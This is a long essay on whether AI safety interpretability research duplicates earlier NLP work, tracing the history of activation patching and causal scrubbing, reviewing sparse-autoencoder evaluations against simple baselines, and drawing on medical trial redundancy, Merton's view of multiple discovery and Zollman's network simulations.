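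One critic went further and defended reinvention itself. The critic argued that people don't notice everything that follows from what they know, so a new description of an old idea can lead them to conclusions they had missed. Working out a method from scratch also teaches a researcher how to develop others. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive, but said this didn't show it had been productive in the cases he listed. His answer is fair, and both sides still need to examine particular methods.

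### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a network cause a particular output. They run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check how the output changes. Patching can show that the network uses the information in its activations, whereas a probe can only show that the information is present.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this procedure to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured bias as the ratio of two probabilities:

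y = P(he) / P(she)

After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, so y was roughly 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, and y rose to about 13.1. The word clearly matters, but this comparison doesn't reveal which components of the network carry its influence. To find out, they did the following:

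1. Run the model on "The man said that" and record the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but replace that component's activation with the recorded value.
3. Calculate y again and compare it with the original 0.14.

The proportional change is the component's indirect effect:

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component's value from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

For example, if the replacement raised y from 0.14 to 0.28, the indirect effect would be 1. Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over many sentences. In a related test with pronouns, they found that patching 10 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all 144.

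Vig and colleagues had adapted the idea from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their health. A statistician may want to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In the language model, the change of word corresponds to the drug and the patched component to the aspirin. They cited the statisticians, so they knew they were borrowing from another field.

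Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, also swapped activity between runs, which they called an interchange intervention. They wanted to know whether the language model BERT followed a particular algorithm when it judged whether one sentence implied another. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", because flowers are plants and "not" reverses the direction of the implication. The algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns and reverses it if the sentence contains "not".

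If BERT works this way, some part of it should store the relation between the nouns. Geiger and colleagues took the vector (a list of activations) at a likely location and swapped it between examples. Under the hypothesis, BERT's answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same when the relations match. After about seven million swaps, they found groups of examples for which BERT behaved as predicted, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678 examples in their dataset. They concluded that the model partly implements the algorithm.

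Geiger and colleagues cited Vig and colleagues and described their interventions, so this case is "knew and cited" rather than a multiple, even though both papers appeared in 2020 and used much the same operation. Geiger and colleagues added a way to compare a network with an explicit algorithm.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) brought the operation to a larger audience. Meng and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the words naming the subject, which disrupted the answer, then restored individual activations from the undisturbed run to see which ones brought the answer back. They, too, credited Vig and colleagues with showing how the method applied to language models.

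Nanda's 2022 guide nevertheless attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues, and Saphra and Wiegreffe later corrected this in a footnote. Nothing in this history shows that anyone invented the method a second time. Researchers kept the references intact as they passed the method along, so anyone who read Meng and colleagues' paper could have found the earlier one, but a beginner who read only Nanda's influential guide had no reason to look.

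### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

The second method has a less straightforward history. After their 2020 paper, Geiger and several co-authors developed interchange interventions into a general theory called causal abstraction. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they built on earlier proposals by the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The theory describes when a simple model faithfully summarizes a complicated one, such as a neural network. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model must have the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

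In 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory, published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method with a closely related purpose. It starts from the idea that any explanation of a network implies that certain activations can be replaced without changing what the network does. Suppose that a small network checks whether the parentheses in a sequence balance, and a researcher thinks that one component records only whether there are as many opening parentheses as closing ones. If that is right, the sequences "(())" and "()()" are equivalent for that component. The researcher replaces its activation on one sequence with its activation on the other, and makes similar replacements throughout the network wherever the explanation allows. If performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

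Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both test an explanation by moving activations between inputs. An interchange intervention can check that the output changes when the proposed algorithm predicts a change and stays the same when it doesn't. Causal scrubbing mainly checks whether behaviour is preserved under all the replacements that an explanation permits.

In the comments on Casper's post, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing might also duplicate earlier work, and pointed to Geiger's papers. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing replied that they had known this work well before they wrote their post, and considered their own method importantly different. They had apparently forgotten to cite it, and hoped to do so in a forthcoming paper. Because they already knew Geiger's work, causal scrubbing wasn't a rediscovery.

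Geiger and co-authors (2025) later described both methods within the framework of causal abstraction, along with activation patching and Meng and colleagues' technique. This shows that the methods are related, but not that they are the same, because the framework also covers sparse autoencoders and methods for steering a model's output, which are clearly different from causal scrubbing.

### How far the groups had merged by November 2026

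Social ties between the groups were growing by 2024. Geiger and Lawrence Chan, lead author on causal scrubbing, both helped organise that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with Geiger, Casper and the NLP researcher Mor Geva.

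NLP researchers had practical reasons to adopt the newer label. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that students were keen to work on "mechanistic interpretability" and that charities concerned about AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for it. A researcher could therefore start using the term without changing their research, so the spread of the term is weak evidence that ideas were spreading too.

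*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a better indication. Its authors include Saphra, Geva and other NLP researchers as well as people who work mainly on safety. They begin the survey's history with neural network studies from the 1960s and 1980s rather than the Circuits thread, and write that scattered communities increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also count much work that predates the term as part of the field's past.

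The convergence goes beyond the historical introduction. Barez and colleagues explain the old objections to probes and the experimental controls that NLP researchers developed in response. They call a method mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and tests a causal claim by intervening. By that standard, probing alone isn't mechanistic, but it can become so if someone alters the direction identified by the probe and observes the effect. They also present causal scrubbing and interchange interventions side by side as two popular ways of checking an explanation.

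Some traces of the split remain. Barez and colleagues mostly leave causal abstraction out of their survey because it needs a different theoretical framework. Their definition of activation patching cites a 2024 paper that Nanda co-wrote rather than the papers from 2020. Citing a recent guide to a method is normal, but a newcomer who starts there will again need another step to reach the method's origin, even though Saphra had helped correct the same attribution two years earlier.

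The main disagreements they describe no longer follow the old boundary between NLP and safety. Some safety researchers, for example, want tools for monitoring and steering models now, without waiting for a full explanation, while others think a complete causal account is worth the effort. People who join a survey like this are among those most willing to work together, so it can't show how widely other researchers read.

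### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of citations between AI safety and mainstream machine learning. The best-known figures on the isolation of AI safety measure its separation from AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among researchers with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorships stayed within one field. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics.

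These numbers are not evidence that safety researchers ignore machine learning. Most of the conferences in the sample are mainstream machine learning or NLP venues, so the safety researchers sampled were already publishing there. The sample leaves out preprints and forum posts, where most mechanistic interpretability work appeared until mid-2023. Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship instead of citations because they considered it a clearer sign of full engagement with other people's research, but researchers can read and cite each other for years without writing a paper together.

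The closest thing to a count of citations between the two communities covers a much narrower pair of topics. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with research on metrics for evaluating generated text. The two do similar jobs, but almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers, and few went to work on metrics. Both safety and mainstream researchers study reward models, so safety researchers alone can't account for this gap. Specialists in neighbouring parts of machine learning may overlook one another in a similar way.

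Other counts measure different things. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a large increase in safety research after 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports continued growth since 2016. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) examines how often NLP researchers outside interpretability cite interpretability papers. It also describes an earlier finding that most papers cited in NLP are less than five years old when they are cited. A count of citations between AI safety and machine learning would have to allow for this, because some of the work that safety researchers missed was already old enough that many NLP researchers would have stopped citing it too.

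## What does duplicated work cost when nobody notices it?

A team that doesn't know about earlier work loses time, and it may also repeat that work's mistakes, test its method against weak baselines, and draw credit and readers away from the original. These problems can occur separately. For example, a team can cite all the earlier work and still choose a poor baseline.

Few people have measured the effects of unnoticed duplication in AI research. Medicine has much better data, because clinical trial reports give the treatment tested, the outcome measured and the number of patients.

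### Medical trials that repeated settled questions

*A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (2011) measured how much of the earlier evidence new trials cite. The researchers used 227 meta-analyses, which statistically combine several trials of the same treatment, to identify the earlier trials each report could have cited. They left out trials less than a year older than the report, which a team might not have seen in time. Across 1,523 trials published between 1963 and 2004, the median report cited 21 per cent of the earlier trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 254 cited none of them and another 257 cited only one.

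Trials cited a median of two earlier trials, regardless of how many existed. Two citations cover a third of the earlier trials when there are six, but a tenth when there are twenty. A reader who traces references back from a recent trial will therefore find a smaller share of the earlier trials as their number grows.

A trial that doesn't cite earlier work may still have been necessary, and its investigators may have considered that work while planning the trial but left it out of the report. A better test is to find out when the question was settled. Statisticians do this with a cumulative meta-analysis, in which they add the trials one at a time in order of date and recalculate the estimated effect and its margin of uncertainty after each. Once the margin excludes zero effect, and new trials only narrow it, further trials add little about that outcome.

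*Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* describes how Lau and colleagues applied this method to a heart-attack treatment in 1992. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that the treatment reduced deaths. Doctors then ran 25 more trials, with 34,542 patients, up to 1988, but these had little or no effect on the estimated reduction in deaths.

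Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, part of an online guide to medical research, describes a 2005 analysis of 64 trials of the drug published between 1987 and 2002. Investigators kept testing whether it reduced the need for blood transfusions long after there was strong evidence that it did. The share of earlier reports they cited fell from a high of 33 per cent to 10 per cent, and none of them cited the systematic reviews of 1994 and 1997, which had already gathered the evidence. Only 7 of 44 later reports cited the largest trial, which was 28 times the median size.

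Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, agreed that the effect on blood loss was probably clear after the twelfth trial, in 1992, but thought that the effect on deaths was not. In 2008 a large trial called BART found about 50 per cent more deaths among patients given aprotinin than among those given two alternative drugs. An earlier review had pooled 52 studies comparing aprotinin with a placebo or no treatment and found no excess deaths. Rosén found that most of those studies had fewer than 100 patients. None of the randomised trials was large enough to detect a difference in deaths, and only seven had set out to look for one. Rosén also found that the largest study, which so few later reports cited, wasn't properly randomised, so some investigators may have had a good reason to leave it out.

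David Henry, who led the earlier review, defended it in a published reply and pointed out that two of its authors had helped plan and run BART. Their knowledge of the earlier trials had helped them design a more useful one. The danger remained in dispute. The manufacturer suspended sales in 2007, but *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk* reports that a European regulator's committee concluded in 2012 that the benefits outweighed the risks for suitably managed patients having bypass surgery alone.

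Some redundant trials put patients at risk more directly. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* identified 983 trials in mainland China that compared a heart-attack treatment with a placebo or no treatment. Of these, 775 started or were still recruiting a year after clinical guidelines had established the treatment as routine, so patients in their control groups went without care that doctors already knew was effective.

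Researchers can get better at citing earlier work. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that, among 4,003 trials, the share citing an earlier systematic review rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007–08 to 71.8 per cent from 2020 onward. One such citation can lead a reader to dozens of trials, so counting citations of individual trials may now overstate the problem.

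Duplicated AI experiments mostly take up researchers' time and computing power, and they rarely endanger anyone directly. But interpretability research has had a problem similar to that of the aprotinin trials, where doctors kept measuring blood loss, which was easy to measure, and left a more important outcome largely unexamined. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability, relied for some time on convenient measurements that didn't show whether the tool was useful.

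### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

A linear probe looks for one property that a researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose the property is whether a sentence mentions a dog. The researcher collects sentences with and without dogs, runs them through a language model and records the activations x₁ to xₙ at one layer. The probe takes a weighted sum of these plus a constant, as a neuron does with its inputs, and converts this score s into a probability:

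p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the weights until this probability is high for sentences with dogs and low for the others. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is much older than language models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It learns a large set of features, each with its own direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. For each input, it works in two steps:

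1. The encoder calculates a strength zⱼ for every feature and sets most of the strengths to zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each direction dⱼ by its strength and adds up the results, to get an approximation x̂ of the original activations.

In other words,

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ + c

where m is the number of features, often tens of thousands or more, and c is a constant. Training tries to minimise

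(reconstruction error) + λ × (number of features with non-zero strength)

where λ sets how heavily each active feature counts against the result. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, both equal to 3, and the SAE has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It could rebuild the activations exactly by using the first two features at strength 3, at a cost of 2λ. It could also use the third feature alone at strength 3, which costs only λ. Training favours the second solution, in the hope that features which explain the activations economically will correspond to meaningful concepts.

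The features come without names, so researchers usually show a language model passages that strongly activate a feature and ask what the passages have in common. They can also use a feature to steer the output of the model it came from. Increasing the strength of a Golden Gate Bridge feature while that model is writing should make it mention the bridge more often.

Safety researchers had good reasons to find this attractive. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers need another way to divide a network into understandable parts. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for, and a network may use concepts that nobody would guess. For example, one small network learned to do clock arithmetic (in which 9 plus 5 makes 2) using Fourier transforms, a tool for analysing waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.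 An SAE might reveal such a concept without anyone suggesting it first.

### What happened when researchers added stronger baselines

Researchers introduced at least eight SAE designs between October 2023 and December 2024. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), most earlier evaluations relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues instead tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, building better probes.

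They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. To make an SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained logistic regression on those features. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and four other standard methods directly on the activations.

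Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher would do better with SAE probes among the available methods. Their imagined researcher picks whichever method does best on a separate set of examples, and only then runs the final test. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best ordinary probe on the final test would have been misleading, because someone who tries many SAEs will find one that does well by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce or unbalanced. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in style or language from the training examples.

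A feature's name can mislead. One feature that apparently detected mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at finding the phrase in English sentences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2021, when they found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT depended on which dataset they used to examine it. Kantamneni and colleagues cited that paper, so the problem can return even when researchers have read the warning.

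The most direct evidence about weak baselines comes from their attempt to explain a 2024 result from Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. The SAE probe used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, so it could draw on every word. The baseline did the same with raw activations, which works poorly because a single raw activation seldom means much by itself.

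Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-text approach on 60 datasets. The whole-text SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last word or word fragment 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for SAE probes that also read only the last one. They then added a better baseline, an ordinary probe that learns which words to give more weight, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on the weaker comparison.

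They nearly made the same mistake themselves. At first they were impressed that an SAE feature could find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but they later found that logistic regression could do it too. The SAE feature's one advantage was that it judged the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

### Steering and the problem of names

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well SAEs detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of SAE features. They had a language model write examples for each concept, so that methods that need labels had 144 texts per concept to learn from.

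The difference in means, one of the simplest methods in the comparison, finds a direction by averaging the activations for texts with the concept and subtracting the average for texts without it. To detect the concept, the method measures how far a new text's activations point in that direction, and to steer the model it adds the direction to the activations.

A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Wu and colleagues combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The averages below cover two layers in each of two models.

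| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an efficient form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

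The SAEs did badly at detection when Wu and colleagues chose features by their published descriptions. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original gap came from bad descriptions or poor choices of feature rather than a lack of useful features. However, this method barely beat counting words, and it gives up one of the main attractions of an SAE, which is that it doesn't need labelled examples.

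For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than any SAE. The difference in means also beat the SAEs, but the linear probe did worse. A safety researcher who had read all the older work on probes would have learned a better way to detect concepts, but an ordinary probe wouldn't have given them a ready-made steering method.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got better results from steering. They suspected that better descriptions would help, so they took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, then kept the best matches. They also tested whether a feature affects the model's output, using a method that Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov had proposed in 2025. Belinkov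 is the NLP researcher who had complained about missing baselines two years earlier. On several of the sites, the chosen features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is weaker than it first appears, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics than on the original ones, which suggests that the new topics were easier. But SAEs came close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, and easier topics can't fully explain the narrower gap. Their work shows that some SAE features steer well if people choose them carefully, but not that an SAE will contain a good feature for any concept a user might want.

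### Ignorance or a reasonable bet?

Ignoring machine learning doesn't explain all of the disappointment over SAEs. SAEs build directly on sparse coding, a decades-old line of research, as Barez and colleagues note. They were also worth trying even though probes already existed, because they might find unexpected concepts. A probe's better performance on 113 known questions doesn't settle whether SAEs can find something nobody thought to ask about. Kantamneni and colleagues accept this limit and say their work isn't a wholesale criticism of SAEs.

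The avoidable loss was the delay in testing SAEs against simple alternatives. Researchers could have trained logistic regression on the same data, which takes little compute, without foreseeing that SAEs would disappoint. By 2019, NLP researchers had already published detailed warnings about misleading probing experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight SAE designs, the newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Better tests in late 2023 might have led some of the people refining SAEs to work on better descriptions or on other methods.

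Reading more NLP papers wouldn't have prevented all of this. Bricken and colleagues included a baseline, but it was a poor one. Prompting, which did best at steering in AxBench, was familiar to everyone who used a language model, so isolation from NLP can't explain why researchers had seldom compared it with SAEs. These researchers seem to have been optimistic about a promising tool and to have measured what was easy to measure, which happens in well-connected fields too. The correction also came partly from inside the safety community. Kantamneni and colleagues did their work as part of the MATS training programme, with Nanda as the paper's senior author.

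Most of the gap between SAEs and simpler methods therefore seems to come from a reasonable bet that hadn't succeeded on these tasks. A smaller part was avoidable, and some teams probably lost months of work to it. The two tests are only partly independent evidence for this, because both relied mainly on SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on its Gemma models. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main comparisons on a model from Meta, with SAEs from a different group.

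### Who gets the credit

Credit is easier to measure when two teams finish at nearly the same time. Hill and Stein studied races to find protein structures. The team that finished second received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, or about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined total. Biologists had expected it to receive 59 per cent fewer. The second team was also 2.6 percentage points less likely to publish at all, and 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal.

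How many citations the later paper loses depends on the delay. Papers released within a month of each other received about the same number of citations, while those that came out eight months late received about half as many as the first paper. Slower teams may differ in other ways, so the delay may not account for the whole difference.

One reason to treat late arrivals more harshly is that they can't easily prove they worked independently. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that once a result is public, nobody can tell whether a second team would have reached it without help. Two protein teams that upload their structures before either is public have dated proof that they worked independently. A team that publishes eight months later usually doesn't, and it may have used the first result. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost the race before finishing were more likely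 to use a technique that relies on an existing similar structure.

Journals add to the penalty by favouring new results. Of the losing papers that appeared in leading journals such as *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 per cent were already under review when the rival paper came out. When Hill and Stein controlled for the journal, the citation gap shrank to about 5 per cent. A paper that narrowly loses may reach reviewers before they know about its rival, but a rediscovery five years later has no such protection. Reviewers may also reasonably ask why the second team didn't search for the earlier work.

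All of this assumes that readers know which paper came first. When nobody notices the earlier paper, its authors bear the loss instead, and the later team may get credit for the whole idea. Fame can make this worse. In races between a well-known laboratory and a less-known one, the well-known laboratory received 66 per cent of the combined citations when it published first, but the less-known laboratory received only 47 per cent when it did. These were near ties with both papers in print, so the figures can't be assumed to hold when a famous AI company repeats an idea years later. They do show that publishing first may not be enough to get most of the credit.

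Junior researchers have the most to lose. In the five years after losing a race, they received 32 per cent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 13 per cent fewer for experienced colleagues. A doctoral student whose paper on probes goes uncited might see a similar drop, but nobody has followed such students.

Nobody has good measurements of how missing citations affect cooperation between the two communities, either. Researchers who expect to go uncited have less reason to share unfinished work. Belinkov criticised safety researchers but still invited them to submit to NLP venues. AxBench came mainly from Stanford's NLP researchers, who thanked Nanda for advice on choosing SAE features and received part of their funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. But a student discouraged by a missing citation would probably change topics quietly, leaving no public trace.

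Researchers who are too aware of their rivals can also waste effort. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* (2025) reports that structural biologists in the most competitive races uploaded their results about two months sooner and at lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between two and six billion dollars since 1971 on improving initial protein structures. Teams that don't know about each other at least have no reason to rush to beat each other.

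### What nobody has counted

No one has added up the hours that AI safety researchers have lost by repeating earlier work. That would require a representative sample of projects, a rule for matching them to earlier work, and a record of how long the repeated part of each project took, which published papers rarely include.

Even in medicine, people can disagree about whether a repeated study was wasteful. *Research Waste in Randomised Control Trials of Spinal Manipulative Therapy* counted 28 trials, with 3,097 participants, that were run after the evidence on one measure of back-pain treatment passed a statistical threshold in 2002. It concluded that more trials would be wasteful. But the calculation didn't allow for possible bias in the trials. If the early ones were badly run, a better trial could still have been worth doing.

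Avoiding duplication also takes time. Suppose a thorough search takes a week, and one project in fifty has a predecessor that would save the team 26 weeks. Searching before all fifty projects would take 50 weeks and save 26. If one project in ten had such a predecessor, the same 50 weeks of searching would save 130. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for AI safety, so we can't easily say how much of the duplication was worth preventing.

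Some of the time spent on duplicated work isn't wasted, because working out a method from scratch is good training, as one of Casper's critics argued. But a student who knows about the earlier paper can get much the same practice by repeating its experiment on purpose, and can check for mistakes against the published result.

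## Can it pay to have several groups work on the same problem?

Repeating a published result usually wastes time, but having two teams work on the same unsolved problem may not, because neither can be sure that the other will succeed. Merton made this argument in 1963, when spending on science was growing fast and officials worried about "wasteful duplication". The Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, an American body, warned scientists when someone else had already done their experiment and helped funders avoid paying for the same research twice. Merton welcomed the warnings but thought that funders who cut duplication wherever they found it might end up with fewer discoveries.

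Their worry had some basis. Martyn (1964), in *Unintentional duplication of research*, surveyed 647 scientists in industry, universities and government. He concluded that the rate of duplication was more than double an earlier estimate of 10 per cent, and that it cost millions of pounds. But a survey like this measures only the cost of the repeated work. It can't show how many problems would have stayed unsolved if fewer people had tried.

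### Merton's case against cutting duplication

Merton called it a fallacy to conclude, once two people have made the same discovery, that science could have managed without one of them. One reason is that this conclusion relies on hindsight. A funder has to choose before anyone knows who will succeed, and usually has no record of how many people have already tried and failed. If the funder gives one grant instead of five, the discovery may not come for a long time.

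He accepted that duplication can be wasteful on routine problems, which any competent scientist who works on them seriously will solve. He called these "the small change of science". Any one attempt at a basic problem is much less likely to succeed, but a solution opens up further research, so several attempts may be worth the money.

Merton also thought that the older, less organised way of funding science had an advantage. When money was scarce and thinly spread, many scientists unknowingly worked on the same problems, which looked inefficient but made a solution more likely. A planner who assigned each problem to a single team would remove the duplication but might also lose some discoveries.

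Merton's last objection was that making a discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Scientists often overlook a published finding until someone rediscovers it. He compared this to a signal lost in noise, which someone has to send again. A finding that two people announce is more likely to be noticed.

More duplication is not always better. Merton pointed out that people use "redundant" to mean both more than the minimum and useless. A second engine on an aircraft is redundant only in the first sense. He proposed that each kind of problem has an optimum amount of redundancy, enough to bring the chance of a solution close to its maximum but not so much that further effort adds almost nothing. He admitted that he had barely formulated the problem of calculating this optimum.

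### How many teams are worth paying for?

A simple formula gets some of the way. Let p be the chance that one team solves a problem within a certain time. The team fails with a chance of 1 − p. If n teams succeed or fail independently, they all fail with a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20 per cent, the chance of a solution is 20 per cent with one team, 36 per cent with two, 49 per cent with three and 59 per cent with four. Each extra team adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail. The nth team adds

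p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a solution is worth ten times what a team costs. Another team is then worth funding if it raises the chance of a solution by more than 10 percentage points. If p is 20 per cent, the fourth team adds 10.2 points and the fifth adds 8.2, so the funder should stop at four. The table shows how the best number of teams changes with the difficulty of the problem and the value of solving it.

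| Chance that one team succeeds | Teams worth funding if a solution is worth 10 times the cost of a team | Teams worth funding if it is worth 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 5% | 0 | 32 |

The top row fits Merton's view of routine problems. The bottom row shows that difficulty alone doesn't justify duplication, because whether a very hard problem should get dozens of teams or none depends on how much the answer matters.

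The calculation assumes that each new team brings its own people, but often the choice is whether to divide the people already available. Suppose four researchers working together have a 45 per cent chance of success. If each would have a 20 per cent chance alone, they should split up, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 59 per cent. If each would have only a 10 per cent chance alone, that figure falls to 34 per cent, and they should stay together.

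The assumption of independence matters even more. Two teams that use the same method on the same data may both fail for the same reason. To allow for this, let c be the chance that all the teams share one approach and therefore succeed or fail together. The chance of a solution becomes

cp + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With two teams, p at 20 per cent and c at 50 per cent, this is half of 20 per cent plus half of 36 per cent, or 28 per cent. The chance of sharing an approach halves what the second team adds. Four such teams reach 40 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if they were fully independent, and adding more teams can never raise the figure above 60 per cent. Two fully independent teams, at 36 per cent, do slightly better than three that have an even chance of sharing an approach, at 34 per cent. A funder may therefore gain more by getting teams to try different things than by adding another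 team.

The formula is crude, since real teams usually share some of their assumptions rather than all or none. It also treats teams with the same approach as identical, although one may work more carefully than another.

### What changes once someone has published

An extra team can raise the chance of finding a result only while nobody has found it. Once a team has published a solution that others can find and understand, the field already has it. A later attempt may help confirm the result, but that is a different benefit, and a team can provide it deliberately by repeating the work from the original paper.

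Merton's argument therefore justifies only some rediscovery in AI. It applies to teams that work on an open problem at the same time, but not to the hypothetical safety team that revives a probe from 2017, because the earlier paper was free online and a second attempt no longer offered any gain.

Merton's point about being heard applies when a finding is public but few people know about it. Suppose each announcement has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the people who could use it. The chance that at least one of two independent announcements reaches them is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent. But the second announcement doesn't have to come from a rediscovery. Someone who has read the first paper can write a review or use the method in a prominent study, as Meng and colleagues did with activation patching. Rediscovery is a slow and expensive way to publicise an old result, though it may be the only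 way if everyone has forgotten the original.

### Can too much contact make a community wrong?

If different approaches are valuable, regular contact between groups might do harm, because researchers who read the same papers may all settle on the same idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this possibility with computer simulations. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his models and tests how far the results hold.

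They illustrate the problem with a group of doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. In Zollman's simulations, the old drug works 50 per cent of the time, and everyone knows this. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors think its rate might be either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. The simulation then repeats these steps:

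1. Each doctor gives whichever drug seems better to 1,000 patients.
2. Each doctor sees the results of certain colleagues as well as their own.
3. Everyone updates their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

If the new drug works for s of 1,000 patients, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is better by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − 1000)

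Suppose one doctor has bad luck and the new drug works for only 480 patients. A result at least that poor happens about one time in ten. It lowers the odds by about 15 per cent, so a colleague who was 53 per cent confident in the new drug drops to 49 per cent and goes back to the old one. That colleague then stops producing evidence about the new drug. If all the doctors switch back, nobody will learn that they were wrong.

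Zollman compared groups of doctors who all see each other's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor sees only the results of two neighbours. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but they were more likely to agree on the worse drug, because one unlucky batch of results could discourage everybody at once. In a ring, somebody usually kept testing the new drug long enough to show that it was better.

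A community needs to keep considering several options until it has tested them properly, and then settle on one. Zollman called this "transient diversity". He also produced it by giving the doctors strong initial opinions and letting them see all of each other's results. But when the doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

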